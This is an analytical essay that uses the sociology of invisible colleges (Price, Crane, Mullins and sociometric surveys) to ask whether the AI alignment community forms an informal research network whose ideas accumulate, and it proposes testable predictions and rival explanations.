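# Invisible colleges and informal scientific networks as a model of the alignment community

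## Invisible colleges and the alignment community

An invisible college is a small, geographically scattered group of active researchers who share work informally and steer a research area. Its members trade drafts, visit one another and argue in letters or at small meetings, so they often know a result before it is published. Sociologists of science took up the idea in the 1960s to explain how specialties grow. The idea is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence act as people intend, because alignment researchers discuss much of their work on web forums, in shared documents and in their offices, and they disagree about whether these discussions produce cumulative knowledge.

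The phrase "invisible college" comes from the chemist Robert Boyle, who used it in letters of 1646 and 1647 for a circle of men who met and corresponded about natural philosophy without an institution of their own. Historians often treat the circle as a forerunner of the Royal Society, founded in 1660, though they disagree about who belonged to the circle.

### Price and Crane

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, revived the phrase "invisible college" in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). By then, researchers in busy specialties could no longer read everything their colleagues published. Price thought they coped by forming groups of at most about a hundred, the largest number that personal acquaintance can hold together. *Invisible college* (Harvey, 2012) reproduces a long passage from the book, mostly about logistics. Members mail each other preprints and "pre-preprints",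 Price's term for accounts of work still in progress. They collect invitations to centres where other members work, stay for a while, move on to the next and eventually go home. They put loyalty to the group before loyalty to their employer. After a few years, Price wrote, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else in the same category". Membership also brings prestige, since the people whose approval counts are the other members.

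Price invited several researchers to a small conference in his office, including the sociologist Diana Crane, whose *Invisible Colleges* (1972) developed the idea into a general model. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalled that they started by asking whether scientists talked to one another about their research and formed groups in any meaningful sense, or simply read each other's papers as strangers. A specialty whose members only read each other's papers may be productive, but it has no invisible college.

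Crane defined the invisible college, in the words Harvey quotes, as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". A research area is the set of people who publish on one cluster of problems. Price had described the college by its size and habits, and Crane placed it within this larger group. Most people in a research area are therefore outside its invisible college, so a survey that found no dense web of contacts across the whole area would not be evidence against her account.

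She found that a few scientists in each area did much of the recruiting and influencing. These leaders linked separate teams of collaborators and brought in ideas from other areas. This openness distinguishes a college from what she called a school, a group of disciples who accept one leader's system uncritically, resist outside influence and may found their own journal to avoid referees from elsewhere. She tentatively gave the psychologists who followed B. F. Skinner as an example of a school. A group with its own forum and vocabulary could be either, and critics who call the alignment community insular are in effect saying that it is a school.

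Crane later called her model "highly speculative". Her data were limited, and each of the studies behind the model examined a field at a single point in time, while the model describes change over time. She also judged in 1989 that later studies had mostly supported it.

### Ties, cores and brokers

The network terms are easiest to understand through a small example of six researchers: Ada, Ben, Carla, Dmitri, Esther and Farid. A tie is a recorded link between two researchers, such as a discussion, a shared draft, supervision or a co-authored paper. Six people can have at most fifteen ties (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and this group has six. Ada is tied to Ben, Carla and Dmitri, Ben is also tied to Dmitri and Esther, and Esther is also tied to Farid.

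Ada and Ben form the core, with three ties each. Carla, Dmitri and Esther are on the periphery and have no ties to one another, so they learn of one another's work only through Ada or Ben. Farid is a cryptographer with colleagues of his own outside the six. Only Esther knows him, so anything that passes between the alignment researchers and the cryptographers goes through her. A person who links two groups in this way is called a broker, and Esther is one even though she has fewer ties than Ada or Ben. If Ada leaves, Carla loses touch with everyone but the other four can still reach each other, whereas if Esther leaves, the alignment researchers lose contact with the cryptographers.

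If only one of the six pairs, Ada and Ben, ever publishes together, a count of co-authored papers would record one tie out of six. It would miss Esther's link to Farid, which may be the most valuable. The argument over alignment depends on ties that co-authorship counts miss in this way.

### The alignment community in outline

Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes testing what AI models can do, securing them and writing policy for them. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Universities became involved later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016, and most academics considered the subject fringe until quite recently.

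Much of the early discussion took place online. LessWrong is a forum of the "rationalist" community, people with a shared interest in reasoning well. Habryka, who rebuilt its software and relaunched it in late 2017, writes in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that it was nearly dead by 2016. The AI Alignment Forum, a smaller and more selective offshoot for technical work, opened in October 2018 and replaced an older site, the Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* quotes the founders as wanting a place where the leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join them.

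Beyond the forums, the community includes safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which do research or test the companies' models. Training programmes such as ARENA and MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, bring people into the field. People from different organisations share offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

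People move between these places. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, one of whose projects became METR, and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A career like his creates ties to a company, two non-profits and a government body.

In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed three reasons that researchers outside academia gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. The first, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", comes close to a member's description of what Price called an invisible college. The other two were more mundane: they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to.

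### Three populations and their sizes

"The alignment community" is too loosely defined to measure, and evidence about one population the phrase covers may not hold for another. It helps to distinguish three such populations.

The published field is the widest, and consists of everyone who has written papers classed as AI safety, including a doctoral student with one paper on tricking image classifiers who has never opened LessWrong. Its size depends on how papers are classified, so a headcount means little without the classification rule. As a rough indication for one part of the field, Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), found over 300 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022.

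The middle population is the full-time workforce, people employed or funded to work on AI safety. McAleese estimated it at about 1,100 in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from his estimate of 400 for 2022. For each organisation he listed, he checked the team page, LinkedIn presence and output, then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of staff. These guesses are probably low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40, where McAleese had 30, and he conceded that he could be missing company staff who work on safety only part of the time. Another reader noticed that his revisions always went upward and suggested that the true total might be 50% higher, or even double.

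Part of that upward drift is an artefact of how McAleese counted. His 2025 version gave every organisation its present size from the year it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. Overstating the early years also makes growth look slower. He fitted 21% a year for technical staff, while his two headline estimates, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply about 26%. If growth has held at either rate, the technical workforce in autumn 2026 is between 700 and 800 by his way of counting.

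The forum-linked group, the narrowest of the three, consists of alignment researchers who discuss work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and in the private exchanges around them. It cannot be counted from payrolls or bylines. A few hundred active people is a plausible guess, given the size of the technical workforce and the number of people in it who write mainly for conferences or for colleagues in their own company. The three populations do not nest perfectly, since an amateur can post on a forum without holding a job in the field or publishing a paper.

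A workforce of 1,100 is too large to be a single invisible college in Price's sense, which has at most a hundred members. It could contain several colleges, or one whose members work in many different teams. The second arrangement is plausible because more than half of the technical organisations in McAleese's table have five people or fewer, and researchers with so few colleagues have good reason to talk to people elsewhere. Such a college is most likely to be found in the forum-linked group.

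Even technical staff disagree about who is doing alignment. In June 2026 two safety researchers wrote in a short post, *PSA*, that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. They wrote that the rest of the field mostly did indirect work such as capability tests, risk assessments, policy and control (measures to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are wrong).

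One commenter replied that "a few hundred" people did direct alignment work, counting researchers who study how to supervise models, make them honest and interpret their internal workings. Another asked why the list included the Alignment Research Center's speculative work on model internals but excluded teams that start from existing methods. In an edit, the two authors admitted they had no strong opinion on where to draw the line.

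Researchers disagree about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones. Those who doubt it will draw a tiny community around a few theorists, while those who expect it will draw a community of hundreds in which the same theorists may well be peripheral. Any map of the network therefore reflects a position on this question before any ties are recorded.

### Whether the ideas accumulate

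Critics say that theoretical work on the forums does not build on earlier work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of current lines of work, said the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost nothing to stop it losing progress. It said researchers had no common knowledge of what others were doing, which projects they had dropped and why, or which old ideas had come back under new names. In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one participant doubted that a community review of posts would help much. They said commenters on the two forums were not very good at engaging with the details of existing posts, and the typical commenter seemed to know too little machine learning to judge a machine learning paper.

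Both complaints come from people close to the field, and they apply more to conceptual writing than to experiments. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a later index, includes several OpenAI papers on topics such as monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour, which have authors and titles like papers in any other field.

Defenders answer that the ideas spread through people and labs' research agendas, and so leave few citations. In a comment on Krueger's *Publish or perish*, a plea to alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics, one reader predicted that good ideas "will trickle out" anyway. Safety-minded researchers in computer science departments would carry them, or machine-learning researchers would get curious and learn the jargon. The commenter also thought publishing would take too much effort, since getting results into a conference would cut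 some people's other useful work by half or more.

Some of this traffic does exist. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* mentions informal networks in which researchers share Google Docs they would rather keep private, and says these networks are hard to scale up safely. *What just happened?*, a history of alignment's turn towards experiments on working systems, has an example that supports the defenders. Dario Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early step in that turn, and one of the main people behind the new approach, but he wrote little in public about his views. Carl Shulman seems to have held similar ideas and set them out publicly only much later. Anyone who dated the ideas by their publication would get the history wrong. But this kind of evidence can be weak, since the claim about Shulman rests on the historian's own impression.

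Citation counts also cannot provide evidence against the defence if many citations would show that the ideas accumulated and few would show only that they travelled by another route. Its defenders need to say what other evidence they would expect to find if they are right.

Price and Crane developed their general model of informal science by studying other fields, with no stake in alignment, and it helps identify what to look for when ideas move privately. Researchers at different organisations should name one another when asked whom they talk to. Their ties should gather around a core, with brokers connecting it to the wider field of machine learning. When a forum idea appears in a lab's agenda, someone at the lab should already have had a tie to its source. All of these patterns can be checked without citations, and if they are absent, the defence lacks a mechanism for how the ideas moved.

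Even if the alignment community has an invisible college, that would show only that ideas circulate. Harvey objects that research on invisible colleges treats circulation within the group as acceptance into scientific knowledge, and does not explain how a research programme is developed, redirected or abandoned. A closed school could circulate drafts just as quickly. To show that alignment theory accumulates, somebody would have to trace a particular idea through the network and find that the people who received it went on to do something they could not have done without it.

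## How the model works and what it predicts

Price's explanation of invisible colleges starts from how much researchers have to read. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) estimated that the scientific literature doubles every 10 to 15 years and had done so roughly since Newton's day. Reading time doesn't grow at that rate, so a researcher who relies on published papers covers a smaller share of them every year.

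### Price's overload argument

Suppose everyone in AI safety writes three papers a year and nobody co-authors. A group of 100 would produce 300 papers a year, a little over one per working day, which a conscientious member could at least skim. A group of 1,100, McAleese's estimate of the full-time workforce, would produce 3,300, or about 13 per working day. Co-authorship would lower both totals, but the larger one would still be more than anybody could read alongside their own research.

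Talking to everyone instead is even less practical. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from 100 people to 1,100 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 604,450, about 122 times as many. If members spent one hour a year talking to each other member, that would take each person 99 hours in the smaller group and 1,099 hours, or about 27 forty-hour weeks, in the larger.

Price's small college avoids both problems by reducing the audience. Members follow the people they know and skip much of the other literature. They meet a few at a time, through visits and summer schools, so the whole group never has to assemble.

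Colleges also tend to get stronger once they exist. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985) quotes Price's warning that they have a built-in feedback mechanism that adds to their power, and that fields and countries without such a circuit may fall behind. Price still wanted to encourage them, partly because they gave researchers status without adding to the number of papers. Someone whose reputation already rests on what colleagues know of their work has less need to publish. This could explain why central people in alignment write few papers, but not why the papers they do publish would leave out their sources.

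By 1965 Price had a second reason for the figure of a hundred. He found that recent papers form clumps, with many citations inside each clump and few between clumps, and that a typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, "give or take a factor of two". He thought these authors were often the invisible college of their field. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield repeat a colleague's remark that Price took data seriously, but not too seriously. His range runs from 50 to 200 people, so the hundred should probably be read as a rough estimate.

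### Crane's stages and the logistic curve

Price's argument explains why a college forms and how large it can get. Crane wanted to explain how the research area around it grows. In her model, ideas spread by contact, much as a new farming method spreads from one farmer to the next. Researchers in an area interest their students and colleagues, some of whom join and interest others in turn. Growth is slow at first because there are few people to do the recruiting, and it slows again at the end because few potential recruits remain. Logistic growth is the name for this S-shaped pattern, and its equation is

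dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of people who have ever published in the area, t is time in years, and dN/dt is the number of new authors per year. The growth rate r is the number of new authors each existing author brings in per year while the area is small. The ceiling K is the total number of people who will ever publish in the area, and 1 − N/K is the share of them who have not yet done so.

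Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 people and r is 0.5. With 10 authors, the area gains about five more in a year. With 500 authors it gains 125, the fastest it will ever grow. With 990 it again gains about five, because only ten potential recruits are left. The size of the area at any date is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where e is the constant 2.718... and t₀ is the date at which the area reaches half its ceiling.

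Crane divided the curve into four stages. In the first, a striking piece of work gives others a model to follow, but the few who take it up have little or no social organisation. The area grows quickly in the second stage, when leaders recruit students and collaborators and an invisible college links their teams. In the third, researchers have solved the main problems or run into results that do not fit, so they specialise more narrowly and argue more. In the fourth, the area runs short of good problems and people leave. Social organisation is therefore strongest in the middle stages, while much of the innovation comes earlier, before most of the researchers have joined.

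Harvey's entry on networks in *Social Research Glossary* (2012) describes a different, four-stage sequence by Nicholas Mullins, another sociologist at Price's small conference. In the "normal" stage, researchers are scattered and form no groups of students. In the "network" stage, pairs and trios talk regularly. In the "cluster" stage, a few established researchers and their students gather at one or a few institutions, and the group often acquires a name. In the "specialty" stage, there is a regular way to train people and recruit them into recognised jobs. Members still know some of each other's work, but the sense of community fades.

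The two schemes differ on alignment today. Crane's predicts that informal contact should be close to its peak while a research area is still growing fast. In Mullins's, the invisible college belongs mainly to the network stage, and a field with salaried safety teams and training programmes such as MATS and ARENA already looks like a specialty. If informal contact were weakening while the field grew, that would count against Crane's scheme and roughly fit Mullins's.

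The S-shaped curve is also weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom objected in a review of Crane's book that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs just as well. According to Chubin, Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar also argued that a specialty has no natural boundary, so the shape of its curve depends on which publications the analyst includes. This problem is acute in alignment because a broad definition of AI safety includes whole branches of machine learning that have their own histories.

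Even a perfect fit would not show that contact caused the growth, because Price derived exponential growth without mentioning contact. He estimated that an average paper receives one citation a year and that it takes about 12 citations to produce a new paper, so the literature grows by one twelfth, or about 8%, each year. A limit on money or staff would make the curve level off. All of this could happen even if the researchers were strangers who only read each other's papers.

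Logistic growth also looks much like exponential growth for a long time. Price calculated that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three times the field's earlier doubling time. McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical safety staff implies a doubling time of 3.6 years, so the change would take about 11 years from the first signs of slowing.

### Seven predictions

Price and Crane offered a general account of science, not a set of tests for a single community. Seven predictions follow from the mechanism they described, though the last extends it further than they did. Each prediction is listed with the result that would count against it.

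1. The research area has a core of about 100 people, within a factor of two. These 50 to 200 people should have many more ties to one another than to everyone else in the area. It would count against the model if ties were spread evenly over the whole area, or if the only dense groups were teams of a dozen or a single mass of many hundreds.

2. Productive people link the rest. Price estimated that roughly the square root of the number of authors writes half the papers, which for 1,100 authors means about 33 people. He found similar inequality wherever he looked, so the mere existence of prolific authors would prove little. The model requires separate teams to be connected mainly through them. If the prolific authors had ties only to their own teams, or if the teams stayed just as well connected when an analyst deleted those authors from the map, the prediction would fail.

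3. Results circulate privately before publication. Members should hear about each other's work through drafts, talks or conversation before outsiders can read it. Price's preprints went by post to chosen colleagues, whereas a preprint that anyone can download today is already public, and so is a post on LessWrong. The prediction fails if most people in the supposed college first see a result when everybody else does.

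4. The area grows in stages, with early innovation. Newcomers should arrive slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, contact should be densest in the middle, and many of the ideas on which later work depends should date from the early years. Equal numbers of newcomers every year would count against it, as would a steady supply of important new ideas from start to finish.

5. Members have many ties to outsiders. Crane thought a research area needs some closure, so that its members return to the same problems and build on them, and enough openness to keep their work from becoming dogmatic. She gave no figure for "enough", so the test needs a comparison. If alignment researchers had clearly fewer ties to other fields than researchers in an area of similar size and age, the prediction would fail.

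6. A trail of citations appears later. Drafts and conversations should lead to papers, and people who exchanged ideas should cite one another more than other authors on the same subject do. Price put the half-life of citations at the research front, where new papers build on recent ones, at two or three years. If citations decline at that rate, about three quarters of those a paper will ever receive from the front should arrive in its first five years. A group whose members still do not cite one another after five years would count against the model.

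7. The loss of a central person or meeting place does measurable damage. If contact carries ideas, then people who depended on a broker or a shared office should afterwards have fewer ties outside their own team, and should be slower to pick up ideas from elsewhere. It would count against the model if they did as well as similar researchers who had lost nobody. The damage should be greatest among people with no other route, such as the alignment researchers in the earlier example who could reach the cryptographers only through Esther.

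The prediction about citations is a problem for people who defend alignment theory by appeal to informal networks. Price thought that dense citation among recent papers probably separates a literature that accumulates from one that merely grows, and he proposed ranking fields from science to non-science by how densely their recent papers were cited. Defenders who expect few citations even in the long run have therefore given up part of Price's model.

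### Four rival accounts

Several of these patterns would also appear if alignment were organised in some other way, and four alternatives seem plausible.

Alignment may be an ordinary specialty of machine learning, whose members learn from papers, code and conferences and talk mostly to their co-authors and office colleagues. Crane meant her model to cover science in general, so ordinary specialties can have invisible colleges too. This account is therefore an alternative to hers only if it includes the narrower claim that researchers get their ideas from public work and informal contact adds little. In that case, closing the Alignment Forum would do little harm to research, as long as its archive stayed online.

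The community could also be a school in Crane's sense. She compared schools to religious sects, which quickly expel members who stray from orthodoxy. The word "sect" needs care because critics often apply it to groups they dislike. Servos (1993) describes how the chemist Henry Armstrong accused Wilhelm Ostwald's followers of treating unbelievers as heretics and controlling most of the channels for criticising them. Armstrong was an opponent, so his complaint is poor evidence of how Ostwald's students behaved. Complaints that alignment is a cult are weak evidence for the same reason. Looking at who alignment researchers exchange drafts with is a better way to judge whether the community is a school.

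An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values and beliefs about cause and effect, and who want policy to reflect them. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term in the early 1990s in work on international agreements. The alignment community clearly has some of these features, since many of its members came to the field through effective altruism or a shared fear of extinction. On this account, people form ties with those who share their values, even if they work on different problems. An interpretability researcher would have closer ties to a like-minded policy analyst than to another interpretability researcher who thinks the risk is exaggerated.

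Employers and funders may also steer the field. Members of Price's invisible colleges put the group before the institution that paid them, but most alignment researchers depend on a company salary or on grants from a few donors. If employers and funders set the agenda, researchers should change topics when hiring plans or calls for proposals change, regardless of what their friends elsewhere are reading. Mullins accepted that a successful group needs money, a place to train students and somebody to organise it. Harvey criticises Mullins for not trying to explain how such resources reach some scientists and not others, which this account would explain for alignment.

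| Account | Ties form mainly with | Ties to outsiders | Citations | Most damaging loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible college | Productive people in other teams | Many | Follow private exchange within a few years | A broker or shared meeting place |
| Ordinary machine-learning specialty | Co-authors and office colleagues | Many, across machine learning | Follow publication, with or without a tie | No one person or place |
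| School | The leader and fellow followers | Few | Go mostly to the leader and other followers | The leader |
| Epistemic community | People with the same values | Many in policy, few among sceptics | Depend little on who talks to whom | No one person, while the values last |
| Field steered by employers and funders | Colleagues and fellow grantees | Follow job moves and grants | Cluster by employer or programme | A large employer or donor |

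The table omits private circulation and a dense core because they do not distinguish the accounts well. A school has both, and so does a large company with a strict publication policy. Outside ties are more useful for telling a college from a school. However, Mullins thought that successful networks come to resemble schools once their members agree on a programme, and that contacts outside the group narrow as clusters form. A single survey that found few outside ties might have been done when a college was at that stage, so repeating it some years later would help.

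The funding explanation is the hardest to separate from the invisible-college explanation, because donors pay for many of the places where people meet. When a funder withdraws and a shared office closes, its members lose their contacts and their income at the same time. A cleaner test would be a case where a well-connected person leaves the field while everyone else keeps their grants and jobs.

Comparing pairs of researchers who share either values or problems, but not both, can separate the effects of the two. Suppose two people both study how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors, but only one has any connection with effective altruism. The invisible college model predicts a tie in such pairs more often than the epistemic community model does.

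Different accounts could be right for different populations. The published field may work like any other machine learning specialty, while the forum-linked group forms an invisible college and funders determine how many people can work full-time. This combination would be consistent with a finding that most people who write safety papers have never exchanged a draft with anyone outside their own lab.

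### Whether the model can be wrong

One objection to the model is that no evidence could refute it, because a defender can always reply that an uncited idea passed informally. Harvey similarly complains that researchers throughout this tradition assume rapid growth requires invisible colleges, and so conclude that any rapidly growing science must have them. He adds that terms such as "research area" and "research leader" are loose enough to describe almost any field after the fact.

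Defenders of the model can also explain away a missing college by saying that the area is at the wrong stage, because Hagstrom suggested, reasonably, that areas with weak organisation might be very young or very old. Or they can redraw the area's boundary until a dense group appears. Chubin warned that membership of a specialty may be only the observer's definition treated as a fact. To prevent this, investigators have to choose the population and say which stage it has reached before they look at the ties between researchers.

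Defenders' reply that informal transfer leaves no citations is sometimes true, but it makes a missing citation weak evidence for either side. Suppose 90% of ideas that pass privately go uncited. Ideas that never passed always go uncited, so a missing citation is nearly as likely whether or not the idea passed, and finding one should barely change anyone's mind. The closer defenders put that figure to 100%, the less a missing citation can support them or their critics.

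Merton described another innocent reason for missing citations, which he called obliteration by incorporation. An idea can become so familiar that people stop naming its source. But people normally cite the source at first, then do so less as the idea becomes common knowledge, so this process cannot easily explain why later authors never cited an idea at all.

Five of the seven predictions do not depend on citations: the size of the core, the position of productive people, private circulation, ties to outsiders and the damage from losses. Defending any of them requires evidence of ties, drafts or changes after a departure, and saying that an idea passed informally does not provide it. The prediction about private circulation also lets others check whether an idea passed informally, since emails, document histories, meeting records and careful interviews can show whether a lab that adopted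 the idea already had a tie to its source.

In a close community, however, an earlier tie is weak evidence that an idea passed between two researchers. In a college of 100 people with 30 ties each, two members picked at random have about a 30% chance of being tied. If investigators traced 20 uncited ideas and found an earlier tie in six cases, the result would match what chance alone produces, whereas 18 cases would be hard to dismiss. Investigators therefore need a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows how often ties would appear by chance. It should pair researchers who work on similar problems, since they are more likely both to know one another and to reach the same idea independently.

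The objection about informal transfer applies to the citation prediction unless someone fixes a deadline in advance, which is why the five-year limit matters. The staged-growth prediction avoids that objection, but it has the problems with curves and boundaries that Hagstrom, Gilbert and Woolgar identified, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

The hardest test of the model is what happens when a person leaves or an office closes, because if the informal ties matter, losing them should have a noticeable effect. If there is no effect, defenders could still say that the network had spare routes, and a dense core may well have them. But spare routes are also ties, so they would have to appear on a map of the network drawn before the loss.

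## Surveys that ask researchers whom they talk to

A sociometric survey, the most direct way to map a network of researchers, asks each member to name the people they talk to, learn from or work with. It can pick up a phone call or an argument over lunch that never leads to a joint paper, so it suits a community whose defenders say its ideas spread through conversation.

Crane recalled that Susan Crawford and Gerald Zaltman also attended Price's small conference at Yale, and all three ran surveys of this kind. Their results mostly agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who didn't know each other, because the three had met to discuss the idea they were testing.

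### Crane's rural sociologists

In 1969 Crane published a survey of rural sociologists who had published on how farmers take up new methods. She mailed them a questionnaire about relationships such as informal discussion, collaboration, thesis supervision and influence on their work, and they could name people who had never published in the area. For her 1972 book she added mathematicians who worked on finite groups, a branch of algebra. Harvey gives the number of authors as 221 in rural sociology and 102 in mathematics.

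Crane looked for two signs of social organisation. Authors in the area should have more ties to one another than to outsiders, and some should be much more involved than others in its social life.

The Science and Society Blog's *Diana Crane* (2011), a summary of the 1969 paper, puts the split at 49% insiders to 51% outsiders. This fails Crane's first test on a literal reading, but an even split can still reflect a strong preference for insiders, because there are far more outsiders to choose from. If, for example, each respondent could plausibly have named any of 2,000 people, 200 of whom had published in the area, the reported share of insiders would be almost five times the 10% expected from random choice.

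Outsiders were also less likely to receive more than two mentions from respondents, and only one received more than ten, so a group of outsiders was probably not steering the area.

For the second test, Crane sorted the rural sociologists by how much they had published in the area and whether they still worked in it.

| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
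| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

The groups add up to 147 people, about 67% of the 221 authors, which may be the share who replied. Only 52 of the 147 were still working on the problem. If AI safety publishing is similar, most people who have written a safety paper wrote one or two and moved on. Finding few ties among everyone who has written one would then be weak evidence about whether the active researchers have an invisible college.

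The eight high producers had close ties to one another and to outsiders, while one of the less productive groups had weaker ties of both kinds. Many people in the other groups named the high producers, who had also written papers with many members and supervised theses. Chubin warned that when an analyst defines a specialty by its publications, a few persistent authors will look central and everyone else peripheral, whatever their real importance. This problem affects Crane's result less than it would affect a count of papers, because the high producers' central position depended on other people naming them.

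### Counting indirect ties

Crane also measured how far the ties reached, using a method devised by the sociologist James Coleman. For example, suppose a group has eight researchers. Hana has published a dozen papers and the others one or two each. Ivan, Jun, Kofi and Lena each have a tie to Hana. Marta and Nils have a tie to each other, and Omar has none. Five of the 28 possible pairs, or 18%, have a direct tie.

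Coleman's method starts with a table, or matrix, that has a row and a column for each person. An entry is 1 if the person in the row named the person in the column, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, this example assumes that every tie runs both ways. Multiplying the matrix by itself counts the chains that have one person in the middle. To find the new entry for Ivan and Jun, the analyst multiplies Ivan's entry for each of the eight people by that person's entry for Jun, then adds up the results. Only Hana contributes (1 × 1), so there is one such chain between Ivan and Jun. Multiplying by the original matrix again finds chains with two people in the middle, and the analyst continues until no new pairs appear.

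In this example, the first multiplication adds six pairs, all among Ivan, Jun, Kofi and Lena. Direct and indirect ties then connect 11 of the 28 pairs, or 39%. If Marta starts talking to Hana, the total rises to 21 pairs, or 75%, and Nils gains indirect ties to five people. If Marta starts talking to Omar instead, the total rises to only 13 pairs, or 46%.

Crane found much the same among the rural sociologists. A tie to one highly productive scientist was enough to bring less productive people into a large network of influence and communication. This is the best survey evidence for the prediction that productive people connect the other researchers in an area.

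This method can overstate how well connected people are, though. It counts a chain that runs through three other people as much as a daily conversation, even though news may well get lost along the way. A tie to Ivan would have raised the total as much as a tie to Hana, but it would have left Marta a step further from Jun, Kofi and Lena.

A researcher who names a colleague as an influence may only have read the colleague's papers, so a network that combines influence with conversation cannot show how much of the contact was personal. Crane compared the research area she studied to a "social circle", a loose group with shared interests in which each member knows a few of the others and much of the influence passes through common acquaintances. Her eight high producers may have been as close-knit as the groups Price described, but the area as a whole was not.

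### Sleep researchers, physicists and crystallographers

Crawford (1971), in *Informal communication among scientists in sleep research*, found a network of informal contacts that included 73% of the scientists in her field. A core group received a disproportionate share of the contacts. Its members also published more than the others and were cited and read more. Information that reached the core could reach 95% of the network, or about 69% of all the scientists she studied, through at most one intermediary.

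That figure describes how much news the network could carry, but people may have passed on much less. If each person passed on half of what they heard, somebody who heard from the core through one intermediary would receive only a quarter of the news that reached it. *Informal communication of scientific information* (Korfhage, 1974) re-examined what appear to be the same data on sleep researchers and raised questions about how to define communication and how it relates to productivity. The definition can change the result substantially. A survey that counts one conversation a year will find a much denser network than one that counts only monthly contact, and the same person may look central in the first and marginal in the second.

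High-energy physics is a more useful comparison for AI safety because of its size. Zaltman and Köhler (1972), in *The dissemination of task and socioemotional information in an international community*, studied 977 theoretical physicists in 35 countries, a little below McAleese's estimate of the full-time AI safety workforce. Their data on discussion partners suggested three broad geopolitical groups, but information flowed fairly freely between them.

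*A note on an international invisible college for information exchange* (Zaltman, 1974) identified a small elite of physicists who were in relatively frequent contact across national borders. Other physicists thought this elite was doing the most important work in the area. Intermediaries passed information between the elite and the rest, much as Esther does in the earlier example. Zaltman presented this as the first sociometric evidence of an international invisible college.

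Zaltman used both ratings of professional status and contacts to identify the elite, so the physicists' high opinion of the group and the frequency of contact are weaker evidence than they seem. The existence of intermediaries is stronger evidence, because the model requires them and an elite that kept to itself would not have any.

Smith (2008), in *Mapping Social Networks among Crystallographers in South Africa*, surveyed the same community twice, drawing respondents from an international directory of crystallographers. Eighty people responded in 1990–91 and 78 in 2001–02, with a 65% overlap between the two groups. The average number of contacts they named rose from 6.7 to 7.6. Most of the increase was in contacts abroad, which Smith attributed to South Africans' greater mobility after 1994, the general growth of international collaboration and the spread of electronic communication.

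Contacts were very unevenly distributed in both rounds. In the first, the average crystallographer was a contact of 2.6 other respondents, while one person was a contact of 25. A decade later the figures were 3.1 and 29. Smith counted eight leaders in the field, the same number as Crane's high producers, although the two researchers chose their groups differently.

Smith's respondents named fellow crystallographers in 57% of cases in the first round and 60% in the second, compared with 49% for insiders named by Crane's rural sociologists. This difference doesn't show that crystallographers are more closed, because Smith counted everyone listed in a directory of a whole discipline as an insider, while Crane counted only people who had published on one problem. A broader definition raises the share of insiders even if nobody changes whom they talk to. A survey of alignment researchers that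 counted everyone in AI safety as an insider would raise the share in the same way.

### A college of six in an online field

In *A Study of Social Organization in Science in the Age of Computer-Mediated-Communication*, Roehrs (1997) asked whether email and online discussion had changed the pattern. She identified 101 US researchers who studied excessive daytime sleepiness and asked each to name the people they contacted about their work at least three times a year. Of these researchers, 47 formed one connected network, 39 had no recorded ties to anyone else in the population, and the rest formed five small separate groups. Within the network she found an invisible college of six, who scored significantly higher than the others on measures of informal communication and intellectual influence.

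Seventy-nine percent of those who replied used computers to discuss their work informally. Online discussion drew in more people, particularly from the periphery. Roehrs concluded that the social organisation of the field had not changed, but that informal news now spread through conversations on electronic networks as well as through the invisible college.

This is the closest parallel to alignment among these surveys, and it suggests that a forum and an invisible college can coexist. Someone may learn of a new result from a LessWrong post without having any tie to its author, who may have spent months discussing the draft with five friends. If so, forum activity would be a poor guide to who belongs to the college, because the forum most helps people at the edge.

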